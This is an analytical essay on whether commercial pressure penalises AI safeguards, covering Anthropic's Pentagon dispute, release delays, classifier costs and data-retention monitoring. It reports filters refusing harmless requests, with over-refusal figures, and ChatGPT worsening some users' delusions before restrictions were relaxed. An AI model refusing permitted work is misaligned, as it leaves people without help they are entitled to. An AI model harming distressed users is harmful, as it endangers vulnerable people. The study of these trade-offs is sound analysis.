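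According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is true, the dispute was mainly about who should set the limits. Anthropic's limits would not have prevented anything the Pentagon planned to do, but the Pentagon would also have given up little by accepting them.

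Anthropic had answers to the specific complaints. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to Claude's use in that operation. Once a model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or switch it off, and the government submitted no evidence to the contrary. One documented set of refusals occurred when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

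### The lawsuits

The Pentagon relied on two laws for the label, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. The law at issue in California covers the risk of sabotage by "an adversary", while the law at issue in Washington covers the risk of sabotage by "any person", which makes it easier to apply to an American company with no hostile intent.

| Date in 2026 | Court | What happened |
|---|---|---|
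| 9 March | California | Anthropic sues |
| 26 March | California | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the first version of the label |
| 8 April | Washington | Three appeals judges refuse to suspend the second version of the label |
| 27 August | California | Lin rules that the government's measures were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism |
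| 25 September | Washington | The same three judges uphold the second version of the label by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Washington | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The broad ban operated for about five weeks at most, because Lin (2026) delayed her March order by seven days. The order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The narrower exclusion has survived. Huamani (2026) explains in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work.

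Anthropic argues in its October petition for rehearing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The full court had apparently not responded by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

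### What Anthropic told the courts it would lose

In March three Anthropic executives described the expected damage in written declarations. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, published Reuters' summary of them.

| Business affected | Loss predicted or reported in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million of annual recurring revenue, lost immediately |
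| All work done for the Pentagon | Hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue at risk |
| All public-sector customers | More than $500 million of expected annual recurring revenue could shrink or disappear |
| A partner serving the US Food and Drug Administration | Switched to a rival's model, ending more than $100 million of anticipated sales |
| Financial institutions | Negotiations worth about $180 million disrupted |
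| One other contract | $15 million, paused |
| A financial technology company | Contract cut from $10 million to $5 million |
| The whole company | "Multiple billions of dollars" of 2026 revenue |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. Annual recurring revenue is the yearly value of continuing contracts. Much of what Anthropic listed was business it hoped to win.

The largest figure depends on how customers interpreted Hegseth's announcement. Krishna Rao, the finance chief, said he had adjusted it for how likely each customer was to take a "maximal reading", under which a defence contractor had to drop Claude altogether. For example, a contractor that was due to spend $100 million and had a 30% chance of reading the ban that way would add $30 million to the estimate. The accuracy of the total therefore depends on Rao's guesses about each customer.

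Anthropic had good reason to stress the harm, because a company asking a judge for an emergency order has to show that it will suffer damage that money cannot later repair. A few days earlier, when it had reason to play the harm down, it had assured customers that the label applied only to Claude's direct use in Pentagon contracts and could not limit their other business with Anthropic. The two positions are compatible, because customers can worry about a label that does not legally affect them. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns.

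The named deals are better evidence than the total because they involve actual decisions by customers. But Anthropic chose the examples, and some customers may have already wanted to spend less. The financial technology company said the "situation" with the Pentagon had made it unwilling to commit more money to Claude, but it might have said the same thing if it simply wanted a smaller contract.

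Judges disagreed about how badly the measures would hurt Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that they threatened to cripple the company, based on evidence the government had not rebutted. In April, the appeals judges in Washington considered the label alone and saw only "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Both assessments can be right, because the Washington case did not cover the ban on all business with defence contractors, which was by far the more dangerous measure.

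### The consumer response

Many consumers took Anthropic's side. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports Sensor Tower's estimates that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on Saturday 28 February from the day before. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose 775% that Saturday. Over the four days to 3 March, uninstalls averaged about three times their level in the previous month.

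Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, more than doubling in two days. Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store on the Saturday, and on 2 March it passed ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time. Its in-app subscription revenue rose by 28% and then 25%, or 60% in two days.

Google's Gemini was not part of the dispute, so its downloads roughly indicate how Claude's would have grown without it. Gemini's downloads grew by 9% over the same days, compared with a usual daily rate of 2%. A general rise in chatbot downloads is therefore unlikely to explain Claude's far larger increase. The comparison is imperfect because some people who left ChatGPT in protest probably chose Gemini.

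The App Store ranking overstates the effect of the refusal. Claude had already risen from 124th on 28 January to somewhere in the twenties by 22 February, before Hegseth's ultimatum. Lee also notes that Anthropic had recently released a feature for importing memories, which makes it easier to switch from another chatbot. ChatGPT had 60 times as many mobile users as Claude, so even if Claude had doubled its audience by drawing users only from ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost less than 2% of its own.

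ChatGPT's losses look smaller over a longer period, too. Its daily US users fell by 13% on the Saturday, but many people use it for work or study and don't open it at weekends. The fall from the previous week was only 2%. OpenAI still reported 1.2 billion weekly users in the autumn, so the boycott did no obvious lasting damage.

Lee's figures end on 3 March, when Claude had been in first place for four days. They can't show how many of the new users stayed or paid, but Claude was still a minor consumer product in June.

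Even a lasting gain would have been modest compared with Anthropic's business sales. An article on the LightSource site contrasts Claude's first place in the App Store with Claude Code, the company's coding tool, which was already bringing in billions of dollars a year. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned only $3.2 billion from sources other than businesses' usage fees, and that figure includes subscriptions bought by companies. Even if all of it came from consumers and the dispute permanently raised it by a tenth, Anthropic would gain about $640 million a year, enough to replace its expected public-sector revenue but not to cover a loss of several billion.

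These consumers' motives are also unclear. Some probably admired the two limits, while others may have disliked Trump or OpenAI, or first heard of Claude because Trump attacked Anthropic. Only the first group would reward a safeguard that had received no publicity.

### Was the refusal free?

Anthropic's steep revenue growth after February does not show that the refusal cost nothing, as a simple event study illustrates. The company's run-rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $14 billion in February. If the second figure is for the middle of the month, growth was about 34% a month, and at that pace the run-rate would have reached about $25 billion by mid-April. It actually reached $30 billion in April.

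Defying the Pentagon is very unlikely to explain the extra $5 billion a year that the calculation shows Anthropic earning, because businesses were buying Claude for its coding ability throughout the period. The expected figure is also so uncertain that the calculation could not detect a loss of $1 billion or $2 billion. A separate export-control order in June makes the later months even harder to interpret.

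The growth also occurred while a court injunction protected Anthropic. Government lawyers cited the company's higher valuation as evidence that it had not suffered irreparable harm. Lin replied that the valuation reflected her injunction, which had restored the earlier situation, and that nothing in the record suggested Anthropic would avoid the harm without it. Investors who bought shares that spring were valuing a company that suppliers and customers could legally deal with.

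The cost can still be roughly estimated at $125 million to $800 million. The low figure covers March to December and counts only the Pentagon contracts, worth $150 million a year, that Anthropic expected to lose at once. The high figure adds all $500 million of expected public-sector revenue to roughly $300 million in named deals, though this counts some sales twice and assumes that every threatened dollar disappeared. The two figures equal 0.4% and 2.4% of the $33.2 billion that Anthropic earned in the first nine months of the year. Neither includes customers who quietly chose another supplier, so the true cost could be higher, but it would have to be several times higher to reach the "multiple billions" that Rao feared.

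Even that range may overstate the lost profit. Anthropic was so short of computing power later in the year that it rented more at high prices. A company in that position can often sell other customers the capacity that a departing one would have used.

### Competition or punishment?

Part of what happened to Anthropic was the ordinary competition that selection arguments describe. A large buyer wanted a product without certain safeguards. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI soon made a deal with the Pentagon. Before it resisted, Anthropic had also yielded to this pressure by giving up most of its other restrictions during the negotiations. It lost the work because it insisted on the remaining safeguards, and the Pentagon would have been entitled to take its business elsewhere without giving any reason.

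The rest of the cost did not come from competition. Neither a dissatisfied customer nor a rival could have barred defence contractors from dealing with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had exercised its power as a sovereign, not as a party to a contract. Most of the "multiple billions" came from this part of the cost. A test of whether markets penalize care should therefore count the lost Pentagon work, probably worth a few hundred million dollars a year, and leave out most of the rest.

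The government may not have punished Anthropic for its safeguards. Lin found that it had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The same two limits had been in force for two years, during which Anthropic received a high security clearance and government customers had only praise for Claude's performance. If she is right, Anthropic could have kept its limits quietly and lost only one customer. The majority in Washington instead attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term. On that view, even a quiet refusal would have been expensive.

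Government agencies also still wanted Anthropic's models. On 4 March, a day after the Pentagon formally declared the company a risk, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual skill in cybersecurity, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it. Few suppliers are that hard to replace, and a developer with a weaker model, or one that earned half its revenue from defence, would have had much more to lose by refusing.

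## What happened when safeguards delayed, restricted or burdened the product?

In the Pentagon dispute, most of the threatened losses came from government action. Late releases, customers turned away and overcautious filters are closer to what selection arguments describe, because customers and rivals determine how much the developer loses.

### Late releases

By the end of August 2022, three companies had finished strong language models that the public could not use. Anthropic had the first version of Claude. Google had LaMDA, a chatbot it had demonstrated in May 2021 and then held back, partly because executives thought it fell short of the company's safety and fairness standards. OpenAI had GPT-4, which it spent months testing. On 30 November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on an older, weaker model. By one estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million users two months later.

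| Developer | What it held back | For how long | What happened meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | LaMDA, later the basis of its chatbot Bard | 22 months, to March 2023 | OpenAI released ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | The first Claude | Nearly a year, to March 2023 | OpenAI released ChatGPT |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | Seven months, to March 2023 | OpenAI won users with its older model |
| OpenAI | A model with free, downloadable weights | About three weeks, to August 2025 | Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a free rival |
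| Anthropic | Mythos, from general customers | About two months, to June 2026 | Anthropic's run-rate rose from $30 billion to $47 billion |

Dario Amodei has since said that Anthropic probably lost the lead among consumers by holding Claude back. He may be right, since ChatGPT still had five times as many web visits as Claude in March 2026. But even OpenAI's staff did not expect ChatGPT to be a hit, so Anthropic could not have known how much it was giving up. It was also a small company that might have struggled to serve a popular chatbot. The decision is therefore better evidence of good intentions than of willingness to accept a large, foreseeable loss. The delay ended in March 2023, after ChatGPT had started the race that Anthropic said it wanted to avoid.

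Google's delay is stronger evidence for the selection argument. The two engineers behind LaMDA, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left in 2021 after failing to get it released, and founded a rival, Character.AI. In January 2023 the New York Times reported that Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted and speed up its reviews of new AI products. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and bring the engineers back. Advertising profits protected Google from the commercial consequences of its caution, but the caution lasted only weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Google had been cautious partly for safety and partly to protect its search business and reputation.

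The seven months OpenAI spent on GPT-4 before releasing it seem to have done its business very little harm. No rival had released anything as good, and ChatGPT was attracting customers in the meantime. This fits the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which a developer with a larger lead can take more safety precautions without falling behind.

Anthropic had such a lead in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies. It had "tightly limited access due to cybersecurity fears", according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*. The security company One Identity counts more than 150 organisations in Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic provided access. According to Neowin's *Anthropic pulls Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US export control order*, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone in June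 after preparing safeguards, and kept Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, for approved users.

Anthropic gave up two months of general sales of its best model, Mythos, leaving customers outside the programme without it. Its run-rate still grew by more than half in that time, so the delay did no visible damage to the business. Anthropic may also have given up fewer sales than it appears, because its later shortage of computing power suggests it might have struggled to serve Mythos to everybody in April. Withholding a model as too dangerous is also good publicity, as critics have complained since OpenAI delayed the full version of GPT-2 in 2019.

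Anthropic still restricts Mythos, but general customers no longer face a delay. *Covered Models*, a page of Anthropic's current policies, lists three generations of Mythos, all limited to approved partners, and gives each the same date as the matching version of Fable. So since June, Anthropic has relied on filters and monitoring instead of delay, and these have their own drawbacks.

OpenAI took a potentially more expensive step in August 2026. It paused some of its work on training new models to deal with safety concerns, while Anthropic, the safety-branded company, saw no need to do the same, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. OpenAI may have had more to fix, and it still released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

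### Customers turned away

On 4 September 2025 Anthropic closed a gap in its ban on customers in China and certain other countries. Companies from those places had been using Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic said in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that it made the change because authoritarian governments can legally compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. The new rule covers any business more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in the excluded places. An Anthropic executive put the effect on revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

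If that means $100 million to $300 million a year, it was 2% to 7% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion. That is probably a larger share than the Pentagon dispute cost, and Anthropic accepted the loss without an ultimatum. But the figure comes from the company, and Amodei quoted a similar one in February 2026, when he had reason to stress what Anthropic had sacrificed for national security. A lawyer quoted in Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* expected a modest immediate effect, because American AI companies already faced barriers in China and the affected groups were choosing Chinese models anyway.

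Within a day or so of the ban, Zhipu, a developer in Beijing, was offering to help Claude's users switch to its own models. The ban has lasted, but Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, notes that Anthropic admits in its S-1 that third parties have got round its access controls. Anthropic also gives a commercial reason in the S-1 for keeping some customers out, which is that they may train cheaper rival models on Claude's answers, a practice known as distillation. The ban is therefore partly a safety measure and partly a way to protect the product.

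Anthropic has much more revenue at stake in enforcing its ordinary rules. The company estimates in its S-1 that customers who broke its usage policies or commercial terms provided 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic earned this money before it limited or ended the customers' access. The company expanded its detection and enforcement in August and September and expects the share to shrink. It also warned that some customers will return through replacement accounts.

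This estimate suggests that Anthropic is risking revenue for safety, since it is tightening its rules on customers who bring in about $2 billion. But it had already collected the money, so it also made money from loose enforcement until the autumn. No rival has given a comparable figure, so it is unclear whether 5% to 7% is high. Many of the violations may also have been harmless to the public, since reselling access without permission also breaks the commercial terms.

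The amended filing does not estimate how much Anthropic will lose in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). Some of the flagged customers may comply and stay.

### What filters cost

Safety filters add to the cost of every request, including harmless ones. Anthropic mostly uses classifiers, which are AI models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and stop exchanges on forbidden subjects such as making chemical weapons. An early prototype held up well against thousands of hours of attacks by testers, but it refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power to be practical.

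*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an improved version of the classifiers that cut the success rate of test attacks from 86% to 4.4%. This version also raised the computing power needed to answer requests by 23.7% and the share of ordinary requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points.

A year later, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, presented a cheaper design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). A very light first check uses signals Claude has already computed while working on its answer. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a larger, more expensive classifier, which most customers never trigger.

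| | 2025 design | 2026 design |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing power | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Harmless requests refused because of the filter, per million | About 3,800 | About 500 |
| Yearly cost to a hypothetical developer that spends $10 billion on answering requests | $2.4 billion | $100 million |

Engineers cut the filter's computing cost by more than 90% within a year, and a rival that skipped the filter would now save almost nothing on computing. Selection arguments tend to treat such costs as fixed, but competition may have helped reduce this one, because a company that pays to run a safeguard on every request has a strong incentive to make it cheaper.

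Lower-quality answers are probably the bigger burden now. Fable 5's filters cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, according to Bitsight's *Claude Fable 5 and the New Reality of AI-Enabled Third-Party Risk*. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers requests in these areas, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5, but keeps prompts 30 days*. Few customers ask about dangerous chemistry, but security questions are a normal part of programming, so the cybersecurity filter is most likely to bother programmers, who are Anthropic's best market.

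A test by the consultancy ML6 gives some idea of what those customers lose. Fable 5 found serious software flaws that Opus 4.8 had missed, though it took about three times as long and cost 3.4 times as much. The advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group told companies that do a lot of security work to measure, before committing to the model, how often it falls back. Anthropic acknowledged in June that many users had called the safeguards "overly broad". When it launched Fable 5.1 in September, it said it had taken steps to address complaints about them. The filters remain, even for customers whose data Anthropic does not store.

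OpenAI had more trouble with safeguards for distressed users. In 2025, after reports that long conversations with ChatGPT had worsened some people's delusions or suicidal thoughts, it made the chatbot more restrictive. Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times reported in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025) that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version was not connecting with users. He called the competitive pressure the greatest OpenAI had ever faced and set a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

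That same month, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would relax the restrictions in most cases. He said the restrictions had made ChatGPT less enjoyable for people without mental health problems, and that new tools had reduced the serious risks. If the tools worked, OpenAI replaced a blunt safeguard with a better one, as Anthropic did with its classifiers. But outsiders are unlikely to get much stronger evidence of competition weakening a safeguard than the internal message.

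### Thirty days of stored data

The clearest conflict between a safeguard and the market began on 9 June 2026 with the launch of Fable 5. Many large companies use AI under zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not store prompts or outputs. Anthropic refused to offer this for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and would instead keep the data for at least 30 days. Customers with existing zero-retention agreements could keep those terms only on older models. Consumers noticed no change because Anthropic was already storing their data.

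Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that a filter that judges each request separately and then discards it can miss serious misuse spread over many tasks, sessions and accounts. It adds that stolen passwords are hard to detect without a record of normal use. The cloud storage company Box largely accepted this argument. Its *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* expresses doubt that anyone could defend such a capable model without looking across sessions, but says the trade-off still has drawbacks.

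Much of the burden fell on customers. According to the blog TokenKarma, they had to review their policies and amend contracts that promised their own clients that no outsider would store the data. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that many banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not use the models at all, and that Microsoft restricted how its own staff used them. ML6 called the data storage rule the main risk in adopting Fable 5.

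In a risk report published in August, Anthropic wrote that the policy would be unpopular and pose "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". Anthropic was applying the selection argument to itself, but it said it would accept the risk because storage was essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

About a week later OpenAI showed that it would not follow by previewing Private Safety Processing, a system that checks for misuse across related requests but leaves the data with the customer or stores it encrypted with keys the customer controls. Axios reports that OpenAI would receive only a narrowly defined warning signal. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that single requests reveal too little. Its system appears to add monitoring for customers with zero retention, so OpenAI was offering them a more convenient safeguard, not simply skipping one.

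On 1 September Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, along with Fable 5.1. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems check a rolling window of this data and send any warnings to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic has to read anything. Anthropic charges nothing for this, though customers pay their cloud provider for storage. They must also find staff to handle the warnings, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

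The new system was not ready in September, so Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention in the meantime. Willing's headline about dropping the requirement overstates the change, because 30-day storage was still the default in late November. But Anthropic had, at least temporarily, exempted those customers from a requirement it had called essential a few weeks earlier.

| Arrangement | Who holds the data | Can automated systems look across many requests? | Who receives the warnings |
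|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default since June | Anthropic | Yes | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's temporary zero retention | Nobody | Hardly, by Anthropic's own reasoning | Anthropic, from its real-time filters only |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | Yes | The customer |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | Yes | OpenAI, as a narrow signal |

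Competition either weakened the safeguard or made it less burdensome, depending on which of these arrangements a customer has. Temporary zero retention is clearly a weaker safeguard. The damage is probably limited, because Anthropic decides who is eligible, restricts most eligible customers to internal applications and can withdraw the offer. By December, though, the arrangement had already lasted longer than the strict policy before it. Because of the export-control order, customers could use Fable 5 for only about nine weeks before Anthropic relaxed that policy.

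Enterprise Frontier Safeguards could lose Anthropic fewer sales and still be nearly as safe. A bank's security team has good reason to investigate a stolen password, and it knows the bank's staff better than Anthropic does. The system looks weaker when the customer itself is responsible for the misuse, since the warning goes to that customer. Anthropic said in June that stored data helped it study attacks on its safeguards, and it will presumably learn less from data it does not hold. It has not explained how well the system can link misuse spread across several companies' accounts.

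It also isn't clear that OpenAI forced the change. Anthropic says it designed the system with more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks, and it can hardly have done all of that in the few weeks after OpenAI's preview. Customers' complaints probably prompted the work. OpenAI's announcement gave those customers an alternative, which may explain why Anthropic offered zero retention before its replacement was ready.

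Anthropic has never published what the policy cost it in sales. Growth slowed in the third quarter, when the policy was in force for two months, but price cuts and OpenAI's new models came in the same quarter. On the available evidence, customers rejected one form of the safeguard and accepted another that provided most of the same protection. The selection argument correctly predicted that Anthropic would give way, but not that both companies would build ways to monitor customers they had largely not monitored before.

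### Eighteen days without Fable

No leading developer seems to have voluntarily withdrawn its best model for weeks because of a danger. The closest case is a withdrawal that the US government imposed. On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an export-control order to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. It could comply only by disabling both models for everyone.

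In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, but that the technique had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. In late June, the government allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) puts the interruption at 18 days. The trade site MarketScale puts it at 19 and reports significant disruption to business customers.

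The lost revenue can be roughly estimated as

loss = R × (d / 365) × f × (1 − k),

where R is the run-rate, d the number of days, f the share of sales that the missing model would have made, and k the share of those sales that the company keeps because customers use its older models instead. Halfway between the figures for May and July, R is $56 billion. If Fable would have made a fifth of all sales, and half of that money went to older Claude models, 18 days cost about $280 million. The values of f and k are guesses. Doubling f doubles the loss.

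A loss of that size would not be visible in Anthropic's accounts. The whole shutdown fell in the second quarter, when revenue more than doubled. Growth slowed in the third quarter, as Nolan reports, although Fable was available throughout. The comparison shows that many other factors were affecting revenue, not that withdrawing a model helps sales.

Six months without the model would be far more serious. At October's run-rate and with the same guesses, the loss would be about $4 billion, or 40% of a year's adjusted operating profit at the third quarter's pace. This estimate is probably too low, because k would fall as rivals released better models and customers stopped waiting.

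The order resembles a voluntary withdrawal in one important way, because it applied only to Anthropic and let OpenAI and Google keep selling. In other ways it is a poor guide to how customers would react to one. They had used Fable for only three days, had built little on it, and could blame the government for its removal. A company that withdraws its own model may look either responsible or incompetent. It could also plan the withdrawal to give customers time to prepare, which the order did not do.

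Investors had their own reason to worry because the government could shut down the product, as Roytburg (2026) noted at the time in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*. Anthropic later warned in its prospectus that similar restrictions could return, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The warning did not prevent a record share sale in November.

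Anthropic also could have withdrawn Fable voluntarily. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted government requests to pull the model from the market. His resistance shows that the company would not give up its best model merely because officials were worried. It does not show what he would do about a danger he believed in, since Anthropic thought this problem was minor.

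The shutdown led Anthropic to make at least one lasting commitment, which was to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. It also proposed that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others adopt a common scale for rating weaknesses in safeguards. Bove quotes Anthropic's hope that this will become the basis of "systematic rules for the whole industry". Testing before release takes time, and if only Anthropic submits to it, its rivals can use that time to win customers. Rules that applied to everyone would remove that advantage, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to want them as well as a safety one.

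## Will customers pay for safety, and for which kinds?

Unless the law makes rivals share the cost of a safeguard, a careful developer has to recover that cost from customers. Its chances of doing so depend heavily on whom the safeguard protects. Customers have an obvious reason to pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes, keeps their data secure and doesn't embarrass them in front of their own clients, but much less reason to pay for a filter that stops a stranger from building a biological weapon.

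### Protecting the buyer or protecting everyone else

A bank harmed by its chatbot's bad advice can switch to another developer, but a hospital attacked by a criminal using the same model has no business to withdraw. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a sale an externality, and buyers and sellers tend to neglect such costs unless somebody makes one of them pay.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, applies this distinction to AI accidents. A seller whose product harms its customers loses sales and can also be sued. If the product harms outsiders, most of the pressure on the seller has to come from the law. Trout works for an AI insurance company and argues for compulsory insurance against AI catastrophes, so he has an interest in finding market failures, but this part of his argument is standard in the economics of accidents.

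Markets don't reward every kind of buyer protection either. Customers can check whether code runs, but a company that uses a model throughout its business can't easily foresee everything that might go wrong. The research Trout reviews suggests that sellers take less care when customers can see less of it. The benefit of a safeguard against a once-in-fifty-years disaster is especially hard to see, because there is none in most years. Trout therefore expects competition to lead developers to reduce hallucinations (false statements that models present as fact) but neglect catastrophic risks. The insurance market in 2025 fitted this pattern, with new policies that covered small and medium-sized AI accidents that harmed customers, but not catastrophes.

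Some practices protect both groups, as these examples show.

| Practice | What the buyer gets | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to make fewer false statements | Fewer costly mistakes | Less misinformation |
| Monitoring use across many sessions | Warning of stolen passwords | Detection of organised misuse |
| Filtering requests about weapons | Very little, and some refusals of harmless requests | Attacks become harder |
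| Delaying a release to test for dangerous abilities | Perhaps a more reliable model, but later | Time to prepare defences |

When a safeguard benefits both customers and outsiders, customers may pay to protect outsiders without meaning to. But a developer that builds only what customers ask for will end up with just the part of the safeguard that protects customers, which is roughly what happened in the dispute over stored data.

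### Who gains from a safer model?

Even when customers want safety, the developer may not earn enough from providing it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, published a mathematical model of this problem in October. One AI provider sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency loses customers or pays a fine. The provider suffers no direct loss. Everyone tries to maximise profit, and they act in this order:

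1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training, which benefits all the firms.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over its fee.
3. Each firm decides how much further safety training to pay for, which benefits only itself.
4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

For each unit it sells, a firm's costs of production and accidents, before the provider's fee, are

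c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β,

where n is the amount of safety data the provider uses in training and k is the amount the firm adds. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general data suit the firm's particular task less well than its own. Training cannot reduce a. The size of b determines how much accidents cost, and β determines how quickly training prevents them. Early training helps a lot, and each further addition helps less.

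A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, and it takes some of those sales from other agencies. It has no reason to care about their loss. If five firms sell moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), then by Tsoy's formulas a small cut in one firm's costs is worth 2.3 times as much to that firm as to all five together. Each firm therefore spends more on safety than it would if the five agreed to maximise their joint profit.

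The extra safety spending is excessive only in terms of the firms' combined profits. Their customers benefit from it, and outsiders may too. But adding competitors does not always increase safety, because it also leaves each firm with fewer sales and so less to gain from preventing accidents.

The provider has the opposite problem, because it benefits from safety only through the fees it can negotiate. Here is a simple illustration with invented numbers. Five firms would each save $10 million on their own safety work if the provider spent $30 million on better training. The industry would gain $50 million for $30 million. But the provider has to spend the money before it bargains, and with equal bargaining power it can recover only half of the firms' savings:

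0.5 × 5 × $10 million = $25 million.

It would lose $5 million, so it does not invest, and the industry misses a net gain of $20 million.

The firms could solve this by paying in advance. If each promised $8 million, all five firms and the provider would be better off. But any one firm could refuse and let the other four cover the cost.

The calculation assumes that firms pay a fixed subscription. If they pay by use, higher fees also discourage them from using the AI model, and the provider in this example would recover only about $21 million. The second case is probably closer to Anthropic's position, since most of its revenue comes from usage fees.

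Tsoy's assumptions give the provider weaker safety incentives than Anthropic has, because the provider has no reputation to lose, while a developer with a famous brand can lose customers directly when its AI causes a scandal. The assumptions are also too favourable to safety in another way. They imply that extra safety training never makes the AI less useful, but real filters sometimes refuse harmless requests.

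Tsoy also explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk. The companies respond only to harm that costs one of them money, so an injury to an outsider doesn't affect their decisions unless it leads to a fine or lost sales. Higher fines would increase their spending on safety but also reduce profits, and might slow AI adoption.

Rival providers matter less in this model than selection arguments would suggest. In an appendix, Tsoy argues that rivals would push down fees without changing how much a provider invests in safety, as long as customers find it hard to switch. It isn't clear that switching is hard. Rebuilding software around another AI model takes work, but Anthropic's contracts let many customers leave at will.

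### The problem of a shared reputation

A careful developer may also not get the full benefit of being trusted. Trout points out that customers who can't judge one company's safety may judge the whole industry instead. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years.

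If AI customers react in the same way, a developer that prevents a disaster also protects competitors that did nothing to help. A developer with a quarter of the industry's sales would get roughly a quarter of the commercial benefit but pay the whole cost, so each company would be tempted to rely on the others' caution.

After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to police one another. It inspects plants and shares good practice, and its findings now affect the premiums that operators pay to the industry's own insurer. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of self-regulation, but it also relied on a federal regulator that could take away a plant's licence.

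General trust in AI may be a shared asset that brings the industry more customers without letting any company charge more. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports that people with more trust in AI were more likely to be willing to pay something each month for its help. Among those willing to pay, trust had no clear relationship with the amount. This is only a correlation, and enthusiasm for AI could explain both the trust and the willingness to pay.

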